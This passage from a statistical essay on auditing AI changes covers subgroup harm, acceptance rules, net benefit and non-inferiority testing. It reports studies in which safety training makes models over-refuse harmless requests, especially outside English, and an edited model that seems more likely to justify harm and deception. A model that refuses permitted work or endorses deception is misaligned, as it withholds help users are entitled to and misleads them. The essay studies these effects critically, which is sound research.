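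That estimate is rough because it subtracts only four flips, and because removing experts disturbs the model's calculations much more than reordering the requests does. Some requests may be so close to the border between refusal and compliance that any disturbance of that size would flip them, in either direction. A user whose request flips for this reason may still receive a worse answer, but the same request in slightly different words might receive a better one. The auditor could check for this by sending several paraphrases of each request under both conditions.

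The control also helps show when an apparent worsening could be noise. On Ling-lite, the changed model gave 0.8 points more harmful responses than the original. Rerunning the unchanged model produced a larger increase, 1.5 points, so the 0.8-point increase could be due to chance.

One rerun may not be enough. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues reran their seven main models four times with each of three ways of presenting the requests. Of these 84 comparisons, 4 had a p-value below 0.05, close to the 4.2 expected by chance, and the largest net change was 2.75 points. But when they reran DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which was not among the seven, using requests that included text meant to prevent refusals, one rerun had 3 flips for the worse and 20 for the better (p = 0.0005), although nobody had changed the model. All four of its reruns gave fewer harmful responses than the first run, so the researchers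 concluded that the first run had been unusually bad and compared the change with the average of all five runs.

### Separating chance from real differences between cases

Flips can show that a change affected some cases, but they don't give the number of cases whose chance of success really fell. For that, an auditor needs several runs per case and a statistical model of how the true effects vary. The simplest version splits the variation in the measured effects:

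variance of measured effects = variance of true effects + variance from chance

The auditor can estimate the last term from how much the results vary across repeated runs of the same case. In the running example with 16 runs of each test, the measured effects have a variance of about 635 squared points, of which about 292 comes from chance. Subtracting that leaves 343, which gives the true standard deviation of 18.5 points. An auditor who didn't subtract the chance variance would report a standard deviation of 25 points and overstate how much the effects differ between models.

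Knowing how much the effects vary is still not enough to calculate the share of cases made worse. Many statistical models assume that true effects follow a bell curve. A bell curve with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 18.5 has 47% of its area below zero, so this auditor would report that 47 of the 100 models were made worse. The correct number is 25. The bell curve gives the wrong number because 70 models don't change and most of the variation comes from the five large gains.

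A better model would allow for separate groups of cases that gain, lose or are unaffected. Fitting it requires enough runs to tell the groups apart. After 16 runs, the five 80-point gains would stand out, but the 10-point losses would be hard to distinguish from zero when chance alone shifts each measured effect by about 17 points. An auditor should fit more than one plausible model and see how much the estimate changes. If the estimates range from 10% to 47%, the data don't support a single figure.

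### A case that succeeds anyway

Suppose a targeted test lowers the chance of finding one model's fault from 60% to 50%, but still finds the fault. The case is 10 percentage points worse off if we measure harm by the chance of detection, but no worse off if we measure it by the outcome.

Judging by what happened makes sense when a court or regulator has to decide after an incident whether someone caused harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) takes this approach, treating harm as a yes-or-no question, with the regulation of autonomous systems in mind. Yan and colleagues describe the tradition behind it, in which an action harms a person only if it causes a worse result in the situation that actually occurred.

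For random systems, though, this approach brings back the problem that replaying seemed to solve. To count how many of the running example's 25 losing models had a fault that the targeted test missed but the standard test would have found, the auditor has to know how chance outcomes in one run relate to those in the other. The average count is 2.5 models if the outcomes match as closely as possible, 7.5 if they are unrelated, and 12.5 if they are as opposed as possible. No experiment can determine which count is right, because once two conversations contain different words, a random choice in one has no natural counterpart in the other.

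The decision to adopt a test is better based on chances, because the auditor makes it before knowing the results and can repeat runs to measure a chance as precisely as the budget allows. But almost any change to a system alters nearly every chance slightly, so the share made worse could approach 100% after a change that nobody would notice. The auditor therefore has to set a minimum size for a loss, which Kallus's method for results measured on a scale allows. The running example has 25 losing models with a minimum of 5 points and none with a minimum of 15.

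### Many tiny losses and one grave one

Counting cases also gives a slight delay the same weight as a death. Suppose a developer with 10,000 users can choose between two filters. One delays answers to 1,000 users by a second. The other delays nobody but withholds urgent advice from one user who has taken an overdose. The first filter makes things worse for 10% of users and the second for 0.01%, yet almost everyone would choose the first.

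Severity weights correct the ranking if one withheld answer counts for more than 1,000 delays. But if the weights are fixed, enough one-second delays will outweigh the overdose as the service grows. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) argue that adding up each person's expected harm can give inappropriate answers for reasons like this, and they draw on decision theory for alternatives. Simple addition also treats one person who is certain to suffer a grave harm the same as 1,000 people who each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of it.

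People who defend adding up benefits and harms can reply that people regularly accept small risks of grave harm for minor conveniences, such as driving to a shop instead of walking. A rule that no number of small benefits could justify such a risk would forbid most of ordinary life. This reply is weaker in the filter example, because the users who avoid a delay are different from the one who needs urgent advice.

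An auditor can avoid some of this dispute by counting grave and minor losses separately. The count of grave losses will often be zero, but some may still occur. If none of 472 requests leads to a grave loss, the true share could still be as high as 0.6%, or about 60 of the developer's 10,000 users if each sends one such request.

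## Harm concentrated in subgroups

A count of the cases a test harms doesn't show whether those cases have anything in common. If the harm falls at random, nobody can tell beforehand which cases to protect, but if it falls mostly on a recognisable group, such as speakers of one language, an auditor can examine that group separately and may be able to prevent the harm to it.

### Losing cases and losing groups

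In the running example, suppose 40 of the 100 models are hardened, meaning their developers gave them extra training to resist manipulation. All 25 models that lose are hardened, and so is one of the five with a large gain.

| Group | Large gains | Losses | No change | Average detection, standard test | Average detection, targeted test | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hardened models | 1 | 25 | 14 | 51.75% | 47.5% | −4.25 points |
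| 60 other models | 4 | 0 | 56 | 38.0% | 43.3% | +5.33 points |
| All 100 | 5 | 25 | 70 | 43.5% | 45.0% | +1.5 points |

The targeted test hurts on average in one group and helps in the other, much as several AuditBench tools helped or hurt depending on how the models were trained. An auditor who keeps the standard test for the hardened models and uses the targeted test only on the other 60 gains 320 points in total, an average of 3.2 across all 100 models. That is more than double the gain from using the targeted test everywhere, and no model's result is worse than with the standard test.

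Under this policy, the auditor gives up the one large gain among the hardened models, which is 80 points on a single fault. The targeted test loses a total of 250 points on the other 25 faults, so if that single fault is more than about 3.1 times (250/80) as serious as each of the others, the auditor should use the targeted test on the hardened models too.

A group's average can hide differences among its members. The hardened group's average is negative, but 15 of its 40 models don't lose. Some models can also lose when every group's average is positive. If the hardened group had its proportional share of losses and large gains (10 losses and two large gains), both groups would average +1.5 points, but a quarter of all models would still lose.

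Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives an invented example with higher stakes. A system that detects people on railway tracks is allowed to miss at most 1 person in 100 million. It misses 1 in 10 billion people with light skin, but 2 in 100 million people with dark skin. If the two groups are equally common, the average is 1.005 in 100 million. Rounded, that meets the limit, so the system passes even though it misses people with dark skin at twice the permitted rate. Wiesbrock proposes applying the limit to each group separately and testing the system on each group in the mix of conditions in which its members actually appear.

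### What safety training costs speakers of different languages

Safety training can make a model less helpful even on harmless requests. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) measured whether this loss of helpfulness depends on the user's language. They compared four released models with altered copies. To remove each copy's tendency to refuse, an engineer had found the direction in the model's internal activity that produces refusals and edited it out.

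Both versions answered the same 300 prompts in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. The prompts resemble dangerous requests but are harmless, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which reply was more helpful. The Safety Cost in a language is the altered copy's win rate:

Safety Cost = P(the judge prefers the altered copy's reply)

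| Model | Safety Cost in English | Average in the other five languages | Gap | Gap when the two replies have similar lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 points | +13.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4% | 39.4% | +10.9 points | +8.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 points | −0.4 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 points | −5.9 points |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that users of other languages are consistently harmed more than English speakers, but the averages clearly support this for only two of the four models. Llama shows almost no gap, and with Qwen3, English speakers are harmed the most. The paper explains the Qwen3 result by saying that the model's safety training fails to take effect outside English, but the evidence for that is thin. On a separate set of dangerous requests in English, the released Qwen3 gave unsafe replies 72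 percentage points less often than its altered copy did. In the other languages, the difference was about 70 points.

The size of the Safety Cost matters as well as the gap between languages. The two versions' win rates add up to 100%, so a Safety Cost of 50% means they were equally helpful. Gemma's is well below 50% in every language, so by this measure its users generally got better answers from the safety-trained version, though the improvement was smaller in other languages than in English. Some Safety Costs are above 50%, including those of Qwen3 in English and Llama in Arabic and Korean, at 54–55%.

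The altered copies are imperfect stand-ins for models without safety training. Removing refusals seems to have damaged Gemma slightly, since its copy scored 2.5 points lower on general tasks in English and 3.0 to 4.8 points lower in other languages. Such damage would make the measured harm from safety training too low. To check whether side effects of removing refusals also explained the gaps, Yoon and colleagues repeated the comparison on ordinary prompts that don't resemble dangerous ones. Qwen2.5's gap disappeared and Gemma's fell to 6.2 points, so most of the difference arises on sensitive topics.

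They also trained two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model that differed only in whether 20,000 of the training examples concerned safety. The harm was again greatest in English, at 57.9% compared with an average of 41.6% in four other languages. This supports the finding for Qwen3, but it can't confirm the gaps for Gemma and Qwen2.5, which are in the opposite direction.

Refusals account for only part of the Safety Cost. On the most borderline prompts, the gap in Safety Cost closely followed the gap in refusals. On the other two sets, the two versions often had similar refusal rates, and the judge's preference depended mainly on how much usable information a reply contained. A developer who counted only refusals would miss this loss of information. The judge's choices seem reasonable because they matched those of a native speaker of English, Korean or Chinese in 88–93% of cases where both picked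 a winner.

### Over-refusal before and after safety training

Over-refusal is when a model refuses a harmless request. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) measured it in 60 languages before and after giving several models additional safety training. They replaced the dangerous words in harmful HarmBench requests with placeholders, translated the rest, and filled the gaps with either harmful or harmless words. Each harmful request therefore has harmless versions with nearly the same wording.

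The model learned first from examples of refusals and helpful answers, then from pairs of answers in which one was better than the other. Each cell in the table gives the rate before training, after the first stage and after the second.

| Model | Harmful requests answered, average across languages | Over-refusal in English | Over-refusal in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 4.3% → 2.9% | 10.3% → 10.3% → 10.1% | 2.7% → 28.4% → 19.8% |
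| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 1.7% → 2.0% | 6.4% → 6.4% → 5.8% | 4.5% → 14.1% → 5.3% |
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 3.0% → 1.4% | 20.8% → 10.2% → 6.2% | 10.3% → 13.4% → 6.3% |

A developer who tested Olmo only in English would have found no change in over-refusal, but in other languages it rose by 26 points after the first stage. The second stage removed only a third of that increase, though it removed nearly all of Llama's. Apertus ended below its starting point in every column.

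Apertus's results after the first stage show how an average can hide a loss. If half of a developer's requests were in English, over-refusal would have fallen by about 4 points overall, even though it rose by 3 points in the other languages. That rise is uncertain, because the 95% intervals before and after training overlap. Olmo's rise is clear, because its interval was 2.1% to 3.3% before training and 26.0% to 30.9% after the first stage.

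Some of the refusals may be justified. Safety experts who were native or fluent speakers agreed with only 65% of the labels that marked prompts as harmless. If the other 35% were harmful, they could account for Olmo's entire 28.4% refusal rate. But the English prompts came from the same process, and Olmo didn't refuse those more often after training, so mislabelling is unlikely to explain the difference between languages. Many refusals were also partial. In a check of Llama and Apertus with a second judge, most of the first-stage increase disappeared when Neuwinger and colleagues counted only complete refusals.

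In both studies, the gap between languages changes direction from model to model. A developer therefore can't assume that a gap in one model will appear in another, or that English speakers always fare best.

### Testing a claim about a subgroup

Medical researchers learned long ago to distrust surprising results in subgroups. ISIS-2 (1988), a trial of more than 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks, found that aspirin saved lives. When the researchers divided the patients by astrological sign, aspirin appeared slightly harmful to those born under Gemini or Libra. They published this result to warn that chance alone can make a helpful treatment look harmful in a subgroup.

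In 2020, Stefan Schandelmaier and colleagues published ICEMAN, a set of criteria for judging whether a treatment really works differently in different groups. For a randomised trial, it asks five main questions:

- Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference in advance?
- Does earlier evidence support it?
- Does a test of the difference between groups make chance an unlikely explanation?
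- Did the researchers test only a few groupings, or allow for the number they tested?
- If they divided a continuous measure such as age, did they avoid an arbitrary cut-off?

An auditor who records beforehand a prediction that the targeted test will do worse on hardened models has a much stronger claim than one who finds the pattern after trying 20 features. If none of the 20 mattered and the statistical tests were independent, there would still be a 64% chance that at least one looked significant at the 5% level.

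A common mistake is to judge whether two subgroups respond differently by comparing separate significance tests instead of testing the difference between the effects. Suppose the auditor knows each model's chance of detection exactly. The 95% interval for the average effect runs from −8.7 to +0.2 points for the hardened models and from +0.2 to +10.4 for the others. Only the second effect is statistically significant, so the auditor might report a benefit for the other models and no clear effect on the hardened ones. But the two effects differ by 9.6 points, with an interval from 2.8 to 16.4 (p = 0.006). These intervals are rough, because a few large gains dominate both groups, but they are good evidence that the test works differently on hardened models.

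The opposite mistake is to see a difference between groups where there may be none. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, sent 75 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B in each of six languages. The model gave no unsafe responses in English, 8 each in Swahili and Bengali, 7 each in Hindi and Yoruba, and 5 in Tagalog. That is 35 unsafe responses out of 375 in the five languages other than English, and Gaikwad reports that a difference this large from English would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.0013). But the test treats all 375 responses as independent, even though they come from the same 75 requests in five translations, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

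McNemar's test can compare each language with English on the same requests. Wherever the results differ, the English result is better, which gives p-values of 0.008 for Swahili and Bengali, 0.016 for Hindi and Yoruba, and 0.063 for Tagalog. Making five comparisons raises the chance of a false alarm, so an auditor needs to correct for this. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by five, to 1%, and only the Swahili and Bengali differences remain significant.

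Holm's method, which Neuwinger and colleagues use for some of their comparisons, is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by five, the next with 5% divided by four, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Here the first four languages pass and Tagalog doesn't. This doesn't show that Tagalog is safer than Hindi, since a difference of two responses in 75 could easily be chance.

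A small automatic classifier produced all the labels in that comparison, and no native speakers checked the machine translations. Correcting for multiple comparisons does not address labeling or translation errors.

### Enough cases, and what to do with too few

Detecting a difference between groups takes more data than detecting an average effect. With two groups of equal size, the standard error of the difference is twice that of the overall average. An auditor therefore needs four times as many cases to detect a difference as large as the average effect.

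The difference in the running example is much larger than the average effect, so it is easier to detect. Even so, with 100 models and 16 runs of each test per model, it would fall just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). About 210 models would be needed for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Strict limits require far more trials. Suppose a group's true failure rate in the railway example is half the permitted 1 in 100 million. By one of Wiesbrock's sample-size formulas, showing that the group meets the limit, with error risks of 5% and 20%, would take about 1.6 billion trials for that group alone. Only simulation could provide that many, and the result would depend on how realistic the simulation was.

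When a group has few cases, the auditor can pull its estimate towards the average of all groups. Statisticians call this shrinkage:

adjusted effect = average + w × (group's measured effect − average)

w = variance of true effects between groups / (that variance + the group's squared standard error)

Suppose helpfulness falls by 2 points on average after a change, and by an estimated 20 points in one language. True effects across languages have a standard deviation of 6 points. If the estimate for this language comes from 25 prompts and has a standard error of 12 points, w is 0.2 and the adjusted fall is 5.6 points. With 400 prompts, the standard error would be 3 points, w would be 0.8 and the adjusted fall would be 16.4 points.

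Shrinkage, which pulls each group's estimate toward a shared average, reduces the average error across all groups but can hide a small group that really is exceptional. The auditor should report the original figure alongside the adjusted one and treat a large gap between them as a reason to collect more data. The choice of groups to average also matters, because a language with little training data may have more in common with other such languages than with English.

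### Groups and side effects nobody named in advance

An auditor can't name every group that might be harmed, and some groups never enter the data. Gaikwad recounts that from 1977 to 1993 the American drug regulator kept women who could become pregnant out of most early trials. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. No statistical method could have found these differences in data that left the groups out.

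When the data do include the group, the auditor can search for it in half of the cases and measure the effect in the other half, the same precaution as for the worst-affected quarter of models.

The harm may also take an unexpected form. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, describe a way to search for changes in behaviour that nobody thought to measure:

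1. Sort a large collection of prompts into topics, and collect replies from the model before and after the intervention.
2. For each topic, show a language model about 20 pairs of replies and ask it to describe how the two versions differ. The description is the hypothesis.
3. Give another language model the hypothesis and a reply to a prompt that played no part in step 2, without revealing which version wrote it. It scores how well the reply fits the description of each version.
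4. Keep the hypothesis if the scores separate the two versions better than chance.

Step 4 uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ensures that, on average, at most 5% of the findings kept are false. This is less strict than Holm's method, which limits the risk of even one false finding, but it suits a search because the auditor will check the findings again.

Pope and colleagues applied the method to a Llama model after changing ten facts stored in it. On a standard personality test, which compares the probabilities of answering "Yes" and "No", its scores barely changed. But with three collections of prompts, the search validated an average of 41 of 135 hypotheses, 37 of 50 and 13 of 15. The edited model often drifted into discussing Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, probably because some of the edits concerned those places. It also seemed more likely to justify harm and deception.

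The method doesn't find differences everywhere. When applied to a model that another team had trained to forget the Harry Potter books, it validated none of 135 hypotheses about personality and values. It did validate about 10 of 50 hypotheses on prompts about people and other subjects, where the model had become vaguer and less accurate.

A validated hypothesis shows that the two versions differ, but not that the difference is large or harmful. For the edited model, the scores correctly ordered a random pair of replies, one from each version, 63–71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many hypotheses also combine several changes, and passing the test doesn't prove each one. The finding about harm and deception comes from a summary of the validated hypotheses, and the researchers didn't test that summary separately.

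To confirm the claim, an auditor could turn it into one measurable outcome, such as the share of replies that endorse deception, and predict that it will rise. The edited and unedited models would then answer new prompts, preferably from real use, and people or a different judge model would score the replies. Rerunning the unedited model would show how much the outcome varies by chance. The auditor should estimate the size of the change from the new replies alone, because the most striking findings of any search tend to look larger than they are.

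Even a careful search could easily miss a rare but severe failure, because it depends on the chosen prompts and examines typical replies.

### Whether the worst-off group should come first

Small groups have little influence on an average. If 2% of users speak a language in which a model becomes 20 points less helpful, the overall average falls by only 0.4 points. One response is to judge a change by its effect on the worst-off group.

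An acceptance rule could compare the lowest group result before and after a change, or it could reject any change that makes some group worse. In the running example, these rules lead to different decisions. The standard test does worst on the 60 other models, finding 38% of their faults. The targeted test raises this to 43.3%, so it passes under the first rule. It fails under the second because detection falls by 4.25 percentage points for the hardened models, even though auditors would still find a larger share of their faults than in the other group.

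Economists have long objected that giving the worst-off absolute priority can block large benefits. John Harsanyi (1975) imagined a doctor with enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. With the drug, one patient, who is otherwise healthy, would recover, and the other, who has terminal cancer, would live a few months longer. Under the rule, the drug goes to the patient with cancer, who is worse off. John Rawls, who had proposed the rule, wrote in 1974 that it was meant for the basic institutions of a society, not for small decisions such as a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi thought it odd for a basic moral principle to depend on the scale of the decision.

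A choice between safety tests looks more like the doctor's decision than the design of a society, so Rawls's argument gives little support to absolute priority here. Derek Parfit's priority view is a weaker version that avoids this objection. It gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, but allows a large enough benefit to others to outweigh them. Tolerating small losses in a group has a similar effect, and that tolerance would belong in the acceptance rule.

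Rules about groups can also reward making someone worse off, a problem Parfit called the levelling-down objection. A developer whose target is to close the gap in answer quality between English and other languages could meet it by giving English speakers worse answers. Developers can avoid this by setting targets for each group's own result instead of for the gap.

A rule that considers only the lowest group result ignores losses in other groups. The lowest result is 43.3% whether the targeted test is used on every model or only on the 60 that aren't hardened, but using it on every model needlessly harms the hardened group. Breaking such ties by comparing the next-worst group favours keeping the standard test for the hardened models.

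In practice, noise can make a subgroup look harmed when it isn't. Suppose a change has no effect in any of 60 languages, and the estimate for each has a standard error of 5 points. On average, the language with the worst result will appear to lose about 12 points. A developer that always tried to fix the worst result would spend most of its effort on random variation, usually in the smallest groups, whose estimates vary most.

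Naming groups in advance, shrinking their estimates and confirming losses on fresh data all reduce this problem. But requiring strong evidence before protecting a group puts small groups at a disadvantage, because 25 prompts can rarely provide it. An auditor can avoid much of this conflict by giving small groups a larger share of the test prompts than their share of users, then weighting the results by actual use when calculating the overall average.

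## Rules for accepting a test that has both gains and losses

An acceptance rule is a condition, stated in advance, under which an auditor adopts a test or a developer adopts a change. An auditor who tolerates small losses has to decide how small, preferably before seeing any results. Two people can agree on every effect in the running example and still disagree about whether to adopt the targeted test because they apply different rules.

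### Five rules and the judgments in them

Let G be the sum of all gains, L the sum of all losses and n the number of cases. In the running example, G is 400 points, L is 250 points and n is 100. The table shows the results of applying five rules to the true effects, first when every model gets the targeted test and then when only the 60 models that aren't hardened get it.

| Rule | Accept if | Targeted test on all 100 models | Targeted test on the 60 unhardened models only |
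|---|---|---|---|
| Positive mean | (G − L)/n is above 0 | +1.5: accept | +3.2: accept |
| Losses count double | (G − 2L)/n is above 0 | −1.0: reject | +3.2: accept |
| Cap on the share made worse | At most 10% of cases lose | 25%: reject | 0%: accept |
| Floor for every case | No case loses more than 15 points | Worst case −10: accept | Worst case 0: accept |
| Floor for every group | No group's mean falls by more than 2 points | Hardened models −4.25: reject | Hardened models 0: accept |

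The positive-mean rule assumes that a point of detection is worth the same on every model, so a one-point gain on one model makes up for a one-point loss on another.

Counting losses double sets the exchange rate at two, so missing a fault counts twice as much as finding the same fault, whereas a severity weight applies equally to both. An exchange rate above one favours whichever test is already in use. If the targeted test were the established one, switching to the standard test would gain 250 points and lose 400, and the rule would reject that switch too. An auditor may have a good reason to favour the test in use, such as safeguards that a developer has built around the faults the standard test catches, but without one the decision depends on which test came first.

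A cap limits how many cases lose but ignores how much each one loses. Under a 10% cap alone, an auditor would reject a test that made a quarter of the models lose a tenth of a point each, and accept one that made 9% of them lose 60 points each. The 10% cap would also allow a switch from the targeted test back to the standard one, because only five models would lose anything, even though those five would lose 80 points each.

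Setting a floor for every case means judging that any number of losses up to 15 points is tolerable and that no gain can justify a larger one. A floor for groups protects the average member of each group but not every member. Whether a test passes also depends on which groups the auditor names, since the targeted test would pass if nobody had recorded which models were hardened.

Each verdict depends on the threshold chosen for the rule as well as on the rule itself. The targeted test passes the second rule if the exchange rate is below 1.6, the cap rule if the cap is at least 25%, and the group-floor rule if the floor is −4.25 or lower. It fails the case-floor rule if the floor is above −10. Someone who chose the thresholds after seeing the results could get any verdict they wanted.

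Using the targeted test only on the unhardened models satisfies all five rules, so people who disagree about the rules can still agree on this option. It also has the highest mean of the options in the table because, as *What's the Harm?* explains, assigning each recognisable group the option with the better average for that group maximises the overall average. One hardened model misses a large gain under this option, but none of the five rules counts that, because they all measure losses relative to the standard test.

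### Net benefit

Every model in the running example has a fault, so the rules above don't have to deal with false alarms. A rule for real systems has to weigh missed faults against needless delays. Medical researchers do this with net benefit, which Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, define as:

net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × p/(1 − p)

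In the release decision, a true positive is an alarm on a faulty model and a false positive is an alarm on a sound one. The value judgment lies in p, the chance of a fault at which the developer would only just choose to delay. At that chance, the expected saving from delaying a faulty model equals the expected waste from delaying a sound one:

p × saving = (1 − p) × waste

The waste divided by the saving is p/(1 − p), so the formula counts each false alarm as that fraction of a caught fault. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. His choice implies that a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A threshold of 5% would imply that an untreated disease is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, according to *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*.

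In the earlier release example, delay costs 30 units and a faulty release costs 1,000, so p is 3%. The targeted test produces true positives on 1.6% of models and false positives on 0.98%:

net benefit = 0.0160 − 0.0098 × (0.03/0.97) ≈ 0.0157

The test is worth as much as catching 157 faults per 10,000 models with no false alarms. Each caught fault saves 970 units, so the test is worth 0.0157 × 970 = 15.2 units per model, which matches the value-of-information calculation.

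A test should also have a higher net benefit than the two policies that need no test. Releasing every model has a net benefit of zero, and delaying every model has a net benefit of about −0.0103. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* applies the same standard to screening for opioid misuse, where a classifier adds clinical value only if it beats both treating everyone and treating no one.

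People who disagree about p can repeat the calculation over a range of values, which Vickers and colleagues call a decision curve. In their main example, 740 men had biopsies and about a quarter had cancer. The researchers thought most men would choose a threshold between 10% and 40%. Throughout that range, using a statistical model to decide who should have a biopsy was better than giving one to every man or to none. In the release example, the targeted test is better than both simple policies for any p between about 0.4% and 62%, so developers with very different attitudes to delay should all use it.

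Developers can also use net benefit to choose between two tests when each is better in one respect. Suppose 2% of models are faulty, and a new test lowers the false alarm rate among sound models by 10 percentage points but also lowers the share of faulty models caught by 5 points. At a p of 3%, missing a fault is 32 times as bad as a needless delay. The missed faults reduce net benefit by 0.0010, but the avoided false alarms increase it by 0.0030 because sound models outnumber faulty ones 49 to 1. The developer should therefore choose the new test. At a p of 0.5%, the avoided false alarms add only 0.0005, so the old test is better.

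The size of a difference in net benefit is easy to misread. *Decision curve analysis revisited* points out that the difference between two tests changes if the analyst counts correct all-clears instead of correct alarms, although the better test stays the same. The two results agree once both are converted into units of harm. To convert them, the analyst multiplies the difference in correct alarms by the harm avoided by catching a fault, and the difference in correct all-clears by the harm of a needless delay.

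Some decision theorists argue that confidence intervals hardly matter, because one should choose the option more likely to be best whether the probability is 51% or 99%. Vickers and colleagues reply that doctors may reasonably want more certainty before replacing an accepted practice, and that an interval can show whether further research is worthwhile. They also warn against judging a prediction model on the data used to build it. A model built from 20 variables of random noise in 500 patients will typically seem to rank a patient with the disease above one without it about 70% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. An auditor who tunes an alarm threshold on one set of models should therefore calculate the net benefit on a different set.

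A stricter approach sets a separate minimum standard for each kind of error. In *Targeted test evaluation*, Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2019) recommend deriving these minimums from the consequences of errors before a study begins, and accepting a test only if its whole confidence interval for each measure meets the minimum. In one study they describe, researchers tested rules for diagnosing bacterial throat infections in children. About 35 in 100 children with a sore throat have a bacterial infection. The researchers wanted to catch at least 85% of infections, or about 30 of the 35, and to prescribe antibiotics to no more than 40 children in 100. That left at most 10 prescriptions for the 65 uninfected children, so a rule also had to correctly identify at least about 85% of them as uninfected. One rule's estimates met both minimums, but its confidence intervals extended below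 them, so the researchers didn't accept it.

Separate minimums prevent a test from passing on one very good figure alone, but they can exclude the better test. A rule that caught 99% of infections and cleared 84% of uninfected children would fail, while one that achieved 86% on both could pass. By net benefit, the first rule is better for any doctor whose threshold for prescribing antibiotics is a 78% chance of infection or lower. An auditor should have a specific reason for each minimum, such as a limit on how many alarms the staff can investigate.

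### Showing that nothing got much worse

A study can fail to find a loss because there isn't one or because the study is too small. A non-inferiority test separates these possibilities. The auditor first fixes a margin, the largest worsening that is tolerable, and then accepts the new test only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its effect stays above that loss:

accept if lower limit > −margin

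An equivalence test also requires the upper end of the confidence interval to be below +margin. It suits a claim that two systems perform about the same, but a non-inferiority test is enough when the only concern is whether performance gets worse.

In the running example, a study of the 100 models would give these results:

| Models | 95% interval for the average effect | Statistically significant? | Non-inferior with a 2-point margin? | Non-inferior with a 3-point margin? |
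|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | −2.2 to +5.2 | No | No | Yes |
| 40 hardened | −8.7 to +0.2 | No | No | No |
| 60 others | +0.2 to +10.4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The average detection rate for the hardened models falls by 4.25 points, but an auditor could still truthfully report "no significant difference". The interval includes a loss of almost 9 points, so this result is not evidence that the hardened models are unharmed.

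A study can be much smaller if it only has to show non-inferiority, meaning that the test doesn't reduce detection by more than a modest margin. If the true average gain is 1.5 points, an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority with a 2-point margin requires about 220 models, while the same chance of showing that the average effect is above zero requires about 1,200. If the true effect were zero, showing non-inferiority would require about 670 models.

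*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends equivalence tests for studies of harmful capability uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm when an AI system helps. It measures uplift as people's performance with the AI divided by their performance without it, so a ratio of 1 means no uplift. When a study finds no significant uplift, researchers would use an equivalence test to check whether the effect lies within bounds they had set in advance for policy reasons.

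Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous uplift is worse than a false alarm, which reverses the usual priorities of behavioural science. They want studies to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, instead of the usual 80%. In the running example, that would raise the number of models needed from about 1,200 to about 2,000. They also suggest reporting p-values both with and without corrections for multiple comparisons, because strict corrections can hide real risks.

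Too large a margin can make a reassuring result worthless. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect of concern. If researchers also used it as the margin, an AI that made people four times as capable of causing harm could pass. That might be acceptable for a minor task, but it would not be for a biological weapon.

Even a strict margin on the average change doesn't limit losses in individual cases. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues reduced the number of experts in Qwen1.5-MoE, equal numbers of responses flipped in each direction. The 95% interval for the average change was about −2.2 to +2.2 points, so the change would pass an equivalence test with a 3-point margin. To claim that few cases got worse, an auditor needs a separate limit on the share that did.

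### A safety case that concludes "no worse"

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents one for a government pilot in which GPT-4o replaces one of the two people who score each bid for a contract. Nobody knows the correct scores, so the safety case compares how often the two reviewers are inconsistent under the old and new arrangements.

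Across 200 synthetic bids, the inconsistency rate was 3.0% for two people and 2.8% for a person and the AI. Lee and colleagues conclude that using a person and the AI is no worse than using two people, and slightly better, so the AI review can be safely adopted. They also report with 95% confidence that the inconsistency rate with the AI is below an acceptance threshold of 5%.

Lee and colleagues don't publish a confidence interval, and it can't be calculated exactly from their figures because the percentages aren't simple counts of inconsistent bids (2.8% of 200 bids would be 5.6). If each percentage is about as uncertain as a count from 200 bids, and different bids caused the inconsistencies under each arrangement, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −3.5 to +3.1 points. The AI might have halved the inconsistency rate or doubled it. The interval would be narrower if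 the same bids caused inconsistencies under both arrangements, but the paper doesn't report the overlap.

It is also unclear what the 5% threshold applies to. Their formula applies it to the difference between the two arrangements, but in the evidence they compare it with 2.8%, which is the new arrangement's own rate. On the assumptions above, these readings lead to opposite verdicts:

- As a margin for the difference, 5 points is above the upper limit of 3.1, so the new arrangement passes. However, such a margin would let inconsistency rise from 3% to nearly 8%.
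- As a limit on the new arrangement's own rate, 5% is slightly below the one-sided 95% upper limit of about 5.4%, so the new arrangement narrowly fails.

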